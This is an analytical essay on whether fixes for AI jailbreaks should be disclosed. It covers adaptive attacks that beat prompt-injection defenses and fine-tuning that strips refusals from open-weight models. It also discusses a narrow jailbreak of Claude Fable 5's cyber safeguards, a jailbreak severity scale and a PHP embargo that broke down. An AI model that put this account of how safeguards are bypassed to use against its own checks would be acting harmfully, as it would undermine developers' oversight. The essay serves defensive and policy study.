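A verified defense comes with a test result, but readers can't tell from the word "verified" whether the testers tried to beat the defense or only replayed attacks devised before it existed. Nasr and colleagues examined two defenses against prompt injection that let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but when they designed attacks specifically for those defenses, more than 95% succeeded.

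Small changes to a known attack are sometimes enough to break a defense. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that two researchers made three changes to the attack another defense's developers had used in their own evaluation, and that the modified attack succeeded every time against both models those developers had released.

Other defenses keep some of their value. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), one adaptive attack succeeded in 50% of attempts against an AI agent with no defense, 39.9% with one defense, and 35.2% with another. A developer might reasonably install either defense. But such defenses can stop almost all fixed attacks, so anyone who had seen only tests with fixed attacks would expect far more protection.

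The 88% block rate in the CLS Labs example comes from attackers who didn't adapt to the defense, so readers should treat it as a best case. *DistillGuard* also tested only attackers who didn't adapt, and describes its measurements as upper bounds on the protection the defenses can provide.

This kind of test is still useful. Many people who misuse AI models copy prompts from the internet and give up when they fail, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A record that a defense blocks 88% of attempts with a known technique is informative, but shortening it to "blocks 88% of jailbreaks" would be misleading, probably more to defenders than to attackers, who can test the defense themselves.

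Requiring an adaptive test doesn't fully solve the problem. Nearly all of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already been through one. Their developers had often reused attacks that beat earlier defenses, without adapting them enough to the new one. Checklists can also fail. Researchers began to treat five warning signs of a weak defense as a complete test, passing any defense that showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense could pass this test and still be weak.

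Human testers can find attacks that automated ones miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of problems, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together solved every one. If a defense survived a test like that, it would show only that capable people had tried hard to break it and failed, which doesn't prove that the defense works.

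A remediation record should therefore describe the testers as well as the result, which a developer can do without publishing any of the attack prompts. Readers need to know whether the testers had read the design or had access to the model's weights, how many attempts they made, and whether any of them were human experts. Readers also need the success rate of the best attack the testers found, because an average over many weak attacks can hide one that nearly always works.

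## Open and closed weights: who can apply the fix

The second premise of the argument for secrecy is that attackers can use what they learn before everyone exposed to the attack is protected. This usually holds for software, because many organizations take weeks to install a patch. For an AI model, whether it holds depends mostly on who runs the model. A developer that runs its own model can often protect all its users within days of learning about a jailbreak, but nobody can do that for a model that people have already downloaded.

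### How a fix reaches a closed model's users

Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak to the developer of a closed model. The developer reproduces it, generates similar prompts, trains a new version of its classifier on them and checks that it doesn't block too many harmless requests. Once the developer replaces the old classifier on its servers, every request goes through the new one, including those from attackers. Users don't have to install anything, and they can't refuse the change. If the developer publishes a remediation record the next day, the model's patch gap has already closed.

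The developer can also undo a fix that causes trouble. Anthropic tells its customers that its classifiers might change in response to feedback, so it can release a strict filter quickly and loosen it later. Computing demands and unnecessary refusals are less of an obstacle than they were. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* needs one-fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's baseline classifier and refuses only 0.05% of real traffic. The filter in the CLS Labs example wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, at least 40 times that rate.

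To reach every user at once, though, the developer has to apply the fix to every version of its model and every service that offers it. Longpre and colleagues note that Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and that people use it through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Anthropic also gave Fable 5's classifiers a larger safety margin than those of its other models, so a fix that works on one model may need adjusting for another.

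### Rapid response

How long a closed model stays exposed depends on how quickly its developer can produce a fix. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class each one belongs to, rather than rely on a single defense to resist every attack. The researchers tested how many examples this takes, using six kinds of jailbreak.

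In the most demanding test, the researchers gave the defense one successful example of each kind of attack. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar attacks per kind, and the researchers retrained an existing safety classifier on them, along with harmless requests. New attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often, and variants it wasn't trained on succeeded 93.6% less often. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, so it had learned to recognize the attacks rather than block more of everything.

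A patient attacker could still succeed after a 93.6% reduction. If a variant worked half the time before the fix, it would work about 3% of the time afterwards. If attempts were independent, someone who tried it ten times would have a better than one in four chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers had also chosen the variants in advance, so the test didn't include attackers who study the new classifier and adapt to it. They also assumed that the developer can tell afterwards which answers were harmful, which is not always easy.

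Later systems are designed to detect new attacks as well as block them. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing filters such as Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, stopped as few as 12% of attacks when the type of attack wasn't in their training data. Its own system treats unfamiliar requests as possible attacks and learns from them. It blocked all the test attacks after a median of two updates. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) detected 3.3% of attacks when it had no stored knowledge of them, and 80% after about 90 attack prompts.

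The most useful evidence comes from a product in daily use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has updated its safety classifier since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training conversations, retrain the classifier and check the result. This takes 16–24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the old manual process took 40–90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over, whereas the team had previously managed three or four a month. Some of the 15 were new harmful topics rather than jailbreaks, and the company judged its own results, but the speed is plausible given what Peng and colleagues found.

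Anthropic also lists rapid response as a separate part of its safeguards plan. If a closed developer can work this fast, protecting its own users is a reason to withhold a record for days, but hardly for months.

Publication can speed up these fixes too. Sangfor's staff find new jailbreak techniques partly in research papers and on security forums. If everybody kept these techniques secret, the company would more often learn about them from attacks on its customers.

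### How a fix reaches an open model's users

Now suppose the tester reports the same jailbreak to the developer of an open-weight model. The developer can retrain the model and publish a new version, but it can't replace the old one on other people's computers. Even if it deletes the original files, other websites may still offer copies. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers who release weights permanently lose the ability to improve safeguards as flaws emerge, control who has access or withdraw the model.

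People also build new models from open ones, for example by training them further on legal or medical questions. A model built from the old version probably has the old weakness until someone rebuilds it from the new version. Even then, the developer could accidentally remove the fix by training the model further. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found that further training on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

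Some operators have good reasons not to update. A company that has tested its product with one version of a model has to repeat the tests before it switches. According to AISI, one benefit of open models is that the provider can't change or retire them.

Suppose an open model with a known flaw has 1,000 deployments, and 40% update within 30 days. If the developer publishes the details on day 30, 400 deployments have the fix and 600 are still exposed. Whether the developer should wait longer depends on how many of those 600 are likely to update.

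| Details published | Still exposed if 40% of the rest update every 30 days | Still exposed if nobody updates after day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 30 | 600 | 600 |
| Day 60 | 360 | 600 |
| Day 90 | 216 | 600 |

Waiting until day 90 protects another 384 deployments in the middle column but none in the last. In the last column, waiting also keeps operators from learning how serious the flaw is, which might have led some of them to update. Nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly operators update open models, so it's hard to say which column is more realistic.

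Deployments also differ greatly in size. If the 400 that updated include the large hosting services, they might handle 95% of all requests to the model. A hosting service controls its own servers, so it can protect its customers almost as quickly as a closed developer can. It can also add its own filter, as did the shared service where CLS Labs' attacks on Meta's largest Llama model never worked. For these customers, an open model may have a short patch gap.

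### Operators who want the fix and users who don't

Some of the 600 exposed deployments may belong to attackers. Suppose 550 belong to operators who want protection and 50 to people who run the model to misuse it. A delay gives the 550 more time to update, but the other 50 will never install a fix that blocks their misuse, however long the developer waits.

Those 50 have little use for the remediation record either. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open model can download it, run it without a filter and retrain it to stop refusing. A jailbreak is therefore much less useful to attackers when the model is open.

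An attack on an open model is still useful against somebody else's copy if that copy has something the attacker can't download, such as customer records, access to a company's email or free computing time. Delaying publication mostly protects the operators of such systems. They are in a similar position to a company with an unpatched server, so the arguments for a short delay in disclosing software flaws apply to them reasonably well. But keeping the fix private does almost nothing to stop someone from using an open model to learn how to make a weapon.

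### Whether safeguards in open weights can last

Developers of open models would be in a stronger position if they could build in a safeguard that users can't remove. Hossain and colleagues tested whether the safeguards in 21 open models survived nine kinds of alteration, some malicious and some meant to be harmless. For each combination of model and alteration, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some models readily answered harmful requests but became much less capable. One model's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

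They rated the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

Five of the 21 models had extra defenses against harmful behavior or tampering. The most effective defense, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model scored about 18% on the general test with TAR and about 45% without it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, tested it against dozens of attacks and called tamper resistance "a tractable problem", but also found that TAR resisted some kinds of attack much better than others.

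Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. They also tuned two defenses against a deliberately weak attack. In the best case, this lowered the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the strong version of the attack, the score was at least 0.82 for both defenses on every model. A remediation record that included only the weak-attack result would make the defense look excellent.

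Most of these models were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, although two larger ones were just as easy to alter. The study also covers only safeguards that teach a model to refuse. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that disabling the model's refusals exposes less harmful knowledge.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model it announced in October 2026. It removed data about hacking from the model's training but kept general programming data. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often but still did better than its predecessor. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot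 didn't set out to teach the model to hack, and that the model picked up the skill from broad training on code. This suggests that filtering can't easily remove the skill without also making the model worse at programming.

The comparison also doesn't show whether someone could restore the lost ability by training the model on the missing data. Filtering does little against a weakness that people discover after release, because the old model stays in circulation even if the developer filters the next model's data.

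The developer can look for weaknesses before it releases the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the model was available immediately on the company's own services and that the weights would follow by November 4. For about 11 days, Moonshot could have changed the model's safeguards for every user, just as a closed developer can. A longer gap would leave more time to find and fix jailbreaks.

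### When one developer's fix exposes another's model

The premise about timing is most convincing when several developers' models share a flaw. If a developer blocks a jailbreak in its closed model on Monday and publishes the record on Tuesday, its own users have the fix, but the same jailbreak may work on a competitor's closed model and on several open ones. Attackers can read the record and try the jailbreak on those models.

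Researchers approached Longpre and colleagues several times with flaws that involved more than one developer, so shared flaws clearly exist, but those cases don't show how common they are. FAR.AI found that some leading models were much easier to jailbreak than others. If a careful developer announces that it has fixed a flaw, there is a fair chance that attackers can still exploit it in a less careful developer's model.

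The competitor could fix the vulnerability quickly if it had examples of the attack. Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each attack, and Sangfor needs about 30. But a working example is also the most useful part of the record to an attacker. The obvious solution is to send the examples privately and publish the rest once the competitor has had time to act.

This could work well for closed models, because a few companies run the main ones and each can protect its users within days. It works much less well for open models. The developer of an open model can use a private warning to prepare a new version, but its users are in the same position as the 1,000 deployments in the example, and some will never update. If the first developer waited until every exposed model had the fix, it would never publish a record of any flaw that an open model shares. A more sensible rule would base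 the delay on how long closed developers and large hosting services need to apply the fix.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The permanent exposure of open models matters more if those models are nearly as capable as closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking the best open model's score on a broad index and finding the first day on which a public closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out.

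Open models seem to be further behind at hacking. The research group Epoch AI compared models on a set of cybersecurity tests in October, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the result for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had tested an earlier version of the same model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a May estimate of the general gap.

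| Estimate | Ability tested | Gap between open and closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The tests differ too much to show a trend across rows, but AISI found that the gap on its own tests had narrowed from 6–10 months for most open models of 2025. All of these estimates use public closed models, so the gap to developers' private models may be larger.

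The time open models take to catch up with closed ones roughly limits how long it is worth hiding a jailbreak for a closed model. Suppose the jailbreak unlocks something that no open model can yet do. Once an open model can do it, attackers can alter that model and no longer need the jailbreak. A 90-day delay in publishing the details covers almost all of that time if open models catch up in three months, and about half if they take six or seven.

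Open models also help attackers exploit fixes for ordinary software. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them. The developer of a closed model can try to block such requests, but attackers can switch to an open model, as Madhavapeddy did in his experiment with the OCaml flaw. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models' hacking skills.

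Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks people have exaggerated the danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he revisits his earlier claim that little had changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of serious software flaws had come to light since he made that claim. He largely stands by it but admits he is nervous about it. He also points out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

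### What outsiders can do with open weights

Open weights also let outsiders test and improve defenses, which is the main reply to the worry about unfixable copies. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights to show that existing defenses against tampering don't last. They cite a review by Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which found the same pattern in earlier research. Inventors often reported that their defenses survived thousands of rounds of hostile retraining, but when other researchers tested them, even the best lasted only several hundred. Casper and colleagues argue that open weights aren't enough for real progress, and that researchers should also share their methods and evaluations.

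Much of the research on rapid response depends on open models too. Peng and colleagues retrained an open classifier and used an open model to write the extra attacks. Sangfor built its classifier from a small open model, Qwen3, and used two more open models, along with GPT-5, to write training data. A company without the resources of Anthropic or Google could likewise use open models and a published remediation record to build or retrain a classifier.

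Operators of open models can also act without waiting for the developer. If they read about a new filter, they can build it and put it in front of their own copy. A closed model's customers can filter the inputs and outputs of their own products, but they can't retrain the model or inspect the safeguards around it.

An open model has helped with defense during at least one attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's accidental cyberattack on the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which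 a hospital can't do. His objection is strongest for small operators without security staff, who are probably also the least likely to read a remediation record and build their own filter.

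## Whether attackers could get the same knowledge elsewhere

The third premise of the argument for secrecy is that attackers would not otherwise have the knowledge. Open models already weaken this premise, since attackers who use them may not need to jailbreak a closed model. The risk from a disclosure or jailbreak depends on the capability gain, which is how much it lets attackers do that they could not do already.

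The capability gain from a disclosure depends on what attackers could do without it, so the gain can shrink while the disclosure stays the same. Suppose a record explains how to make a model find a certain kind of software flaw. Attackers gain a lot from the record while no other tool can find such flaws, but almost nothing once free scanners can. Publishing may also just give attackers knowledge sooner. If they would have worked out a jailbreak after 60 days, publishing it on the first day gives them a 60-day head start, and keeping it secret for a year delays them by only 60 days.

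### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured how often two parties independently find the same software flaw, and their results were very different. These measurements are indirect evidence of what attackers privately know, which researchers can't inspect.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) searched the records of four software projects for flaws that at least two separate parties had reported. It mostly limited the search to serious flaws.

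| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public patch when the collectors obtained them. Other people typically found and made public 5.76% of these flaws over a year and 0.87% over 90 days, although the figure reached 40% over the full 14 years of data. By comparison, Herr and colleagues found that a second report had arrived within three months for 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws.

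The two studies looked at different flaws and counted different events. The RAND collection came from specialists who wanted flaws they could use in operations. Ablon and Bogart suspect that such people look for different flaws than researchers who intend to publish, and use different techniques. Herr and colleagues studied popular open-source software that many people were searching at once, often for rewards. They counted a second report to the vendor, whereas the RAND study counted a flaw only when it became public. The RAND sample was also small, with accurate dates for only about 127 flaws.

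Neither rate measures how often attackers already know about a flaw. The blogger hboeck objects that RAND couldn't measure discovery by outsiders without knowing what every other private group had found. Herr and colleagues' data have a similar gap, because criminals don't report their discoveries to vendors and researchers have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. The records of reported flaws are also incomplete. For example, two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but the project's records credit only one. Some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards, which raises the rate, but both studies probably still understate how often somebody else knows about a flaw.

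Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate can mean either that flaws are very hard to find or that they are so plentiful that two searchers rarely pick the same one. If flaws are hard to find, disclosing one gives attackers something they would have lacked, but if flaws are plentiful, attackers who miss that one can use another. Jailbreaks for weakly defended models seem plentiful, since FAR.AI's random search found dozens of universal ones for Grok 4.5. The search found none for Claude Fable 5, so a working one for that model could be a real gain for attackers. The third premise is therefore more plausible for well-defended models than for weak ones.

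### What AI bug-finding has changed

Reports from 2026 suggest that separate people now find the same flaws much more often. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that the kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week and now receives five to ten a day. Most are correct, and duplicates now arrive daily, which he says "never happened before". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blames researchers who use similar AI tools, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026).

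In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba, estimates that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. That is well above the 12.7% from 2017, though it is one developer's rough estimate for one project. In the same discussion, Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat said that duplicates were arriving during embargoes, and took this as support for treating any flaw that AI finds as already public. A third isn't enough to justify that, because the other two-thirds of the flaws have only one known finder. Bagnall also notes that coordinating fixes matters more now that AI can turn a patch into an exploit.

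Experiments give a better idea of which flaws attackers are likely to find for themselves. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten inexpensive models to find 95 flaws that their company's AI system had already found in eight open-source projects. Five of the models had open weights. The researchers gave each model the right files, with no description of the flaw. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 in four attempts. Three cheaper models, with four attempts each, together found 70 for $66.

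In the main version of the test, there were 21 flaws that every model found, nearly all of them in web languages, and 11 that no model found. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, a language common in operating systems and other basic software.

David and Gervais (2026) got much lower rates in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, which tested models on six flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had apparently found in such software. Their three models also had the right files, but found the intended flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the six. The paper labels one of the other two models Claude Opus 4.7 but gives the identifier of a model from May 2025, so the results partly reflect old models.

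Giving a model the right file removes much of the work of finding a flaw. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested whether seven models could find flaws in the core of Windows without a known target. The best model found 116 different bugs, while three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each. Luna, apparently the model that came first in *HoF-Bench*, found four.

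Whether a model finds a flaw also depends on chance. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) repeated identical scans of small JavaScript programs five times, and 85% of the known flaws that a model found turned up in every scan. Models were much less consistent on the real projects in *HoF-Bench*. When a model found a flaw there in at least one of four attempts, it missed the same flaw in another attempt 62% of the time. An attacker with the same tool as a defender will therefore probably find the easy flaws, but may need many attempts to find a hard one. Disclosing a hard flaw can still help attackers a lot, even though AI has made easy ones close to common knowledge.

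### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026, one of the most capable AI models went off the market because of a dispute about capability gain. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said testers had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

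The US government then learned of the report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

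Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls, could probably do the same. It later tested this and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It said all eight of the other models it named, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

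This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about what attackers could have done with the jailbreak. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* explains that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Weaker models may do well on such code and still do much worse than Fable 5 on flaws that nobody has found, as the Windows test suggests. Testing the jailbroken Fable 5 and the weaker models on the same unfamiliar software would be more informative. Anthropic says that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models and gave access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't publish enough for outsiders to check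 it.

Anthropic's new classifier now blocks the technique almost every time, but Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. So for this technique, the classifier probably took little away from attackers, while programmers got more false alarms. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, since the finding helped get its product back on sale. It published the names of the models it had compared, but not Amazon's report or how many attempts each model needed. The government's position is harder to assess because its letter gave little detail. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily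 strong. If that was their view of the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the original order.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk, according to Fortune (2026). SC Media reports that more than 100 security leaders signed an open letter in which they said models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Several signatories work for security companies, which may have their own reasons to want access to strong models. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order, given what he called the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

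### How Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
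| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to attacks | Allow |

"Dual use" means that an activity is useful to both attackers and defenders. Finding flaws appears in two of the categories, which differ only in capability gain. Once a widely available model can find a type of flaw, requests to find that type move from the second category to the third, even though the requests and Fable 5's answers haven't changed. The boundary goes out of date whenever a competitor releases a better model, so Anthropic has to keep testing other companies' models to know where it is.

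### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes, and the total determines its initial level.

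| Axis | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
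| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is always level 0. For any other jailbreak, reviewers can raise the initial level but not lower it. They can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon or because the jailbreak has exposed a serious flaw in widely used software. Not being able to lower it guards against a company playing down an embarrassing finding, though a company that scores its own jailbreaks can still choose low initial scores.

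Mitchell (2026) reports two of the worked examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A public prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is level 4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is level 0.

In three other hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model and makes it find Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used piece of logging software. Two are set in December 2021, when the flaw became public and no other tool could find it. The capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have had a way into a huge number of systems. The third uses a present-day model. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the gain is zero and the jailbreak is level 0.

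The scale measures gain mainly by whether the output helps experts, which is a weakness because a jailbreak that only lets beginners do what experts already can should score low. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what attackers already have can be answered differently for different attackers. A technique that adds nothing for a state-backed group may add a lot for a petty criminal, and there are many more petty criminals.

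### How publication can raise the score

The scale for rating jailbreaks can also help a developer decide what to put in a remediation record. Suppose a trusted tester finds a jailbreak that works on two companies' models and keeps it confidential, so it scores zero for discoverability. The first company blocks it and publishes a record with enough detail for readers to reproduce the attack. The second company's model hasn't changed, but the jailbreak now gets the full discoverability score for that model. The higher total may raise the jailbreak's level, and under the floor rule nobody can lower it by argument while the second model lacks a fix.

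A record that gives only the block rate and the kind of filter shouldn't raise a jailbreak's level, because readers still can't obtain the technique. Publication also can't raise the level of a jailbreak that gives no capability gain. That gain has to be judged separately for each model that lacks the fix, since the same technique might get expert-level help from one model and tutorial-level help from another. A developer that has checked only its own model could easily underestimate how much its record helps attackers against other models.

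Publishing a technique also gives attackers little help when it is already easy to find. Moussouris described the Fable 5 bypass in a blog post, and news outlets repeated the exact wording. She said the bypass was simple, so it probably deserved a high discoverability score before anyone published it.

It is therefore risky to score a confidential jailbreak's discoverability as zero. Even if the tester has told no one, an unknown number of other people may be looking for it, and the duplicate reports from Linux and Samba show how quickly people with similar tools can find the same flaw. Comparable figures for jailbreaks would help a great deal. Without them, reviewers could at least give several independent testers the same model and a limited amount of time. If two of them find the jailbreak within a week, its discoverability was well above zero before publication, so the published record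 adds less to what attackers could have learned anyway.

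## Whether a fix can be kept secret until users are protected

If attackers don't already know about a weakness, a developer can keep it from them only while everyone who does know stays quiet. The fourth premise of the argument for secrecy assumes that this is feasible. Software makers can often keep a weakness secret until the fix is ready, but not until users have installed it, because they have to release the patch first, which makes it available to attackers too. The developer of a closed model can avoid this problem by protecting its users without sending them anything.

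### How an embargo works and why it weakens

PHP runs more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) is an interview with an engineer from the PHP Foundation, which pays several of the language's main developers. Dusch explained that the project publishes only source code, while most people install a version that somebody else has packaged. A fix has to go through Linux distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, then ready-made server images, and then the images that other people build on top of those. If the developers published a patch before these groups had packaged it, attackers could study it while most users had nothing to install.

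Under an embargo, the developers give these groups the patch early and agree with them on a release time. Each group builds and tests its own version and holds it until that time. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare can use the same period to write rules that block the attack, which helps websites that patch late.

The secret becomes harder to keep as more organizations learn it. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the release date, ten organizations would all keep it about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a hundred would do so only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To reach 90% with a hundred organizations, each one's leak risk would have to be about 0.1%. Real organizations differ a lot in how careful they are, and the risk also grows with the number of employees who know and the length of the embargo.

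Distributors also have a reason to release a fix before the agreed time. Doing so protects their own customers sooner, while the added risk falls mostly on other companies' customers. The temptation is strongest when a distributor suspects the secret is about to get out anyway.

### From a theoretical flaw to a working attack

Two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, became public in October 2026. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives their history. The more important flaw involved PHP's limit on how much memory a request can use. If a request reached the limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave incomplete internal data behind and later treat it as valid. In some common setups, an attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in.

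A PHP developer noticed the first signs of this flaw in 2024, while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. Someone suggested an attack might be possible, but nobody found a concrete way to carry one out, and the team had other flaws with clearer consequences to fix.

The team drew up several possible fixes, which could variously stop existing programs from working, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or force changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation has since called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

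AI-assisted work showed that the danger was real. PHP had joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models, and the security firm Calif began an audit under the program on July 30, 2026. Twelve days later, on August 11, Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The security company Wiz found more ways to attack it in August, and OpenAI found others in September.

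The fix then became the Foundation's top security priority. The team planned to release it on October 22, which was 72 days after the first reports. Dusch said that the same mistake could appear in many places in PHP's code, and that missing even one would mean another release.

### How the secret got out

The embargo broke down in the last two days. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the two flaws' CVE numbers began circulating on forums and social media on October 20, along with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. The Foundation brought its public warning forward and moved the release up by a day. Distributors were still packaging the fix, so the Foundation didn't release it immediately.

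| Time (UTC) | What came out | What attackers could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers | A fix for serious PHP flaws was coming |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif's video of its attack | The attack worked on real targets, plus some further details |
| October 21, 07:41 | Server images from Chainguard with the fix installed | The fix itself, in machine code |
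| October 21, about 14:00 | The official release | The source code of the fix and a technical description |

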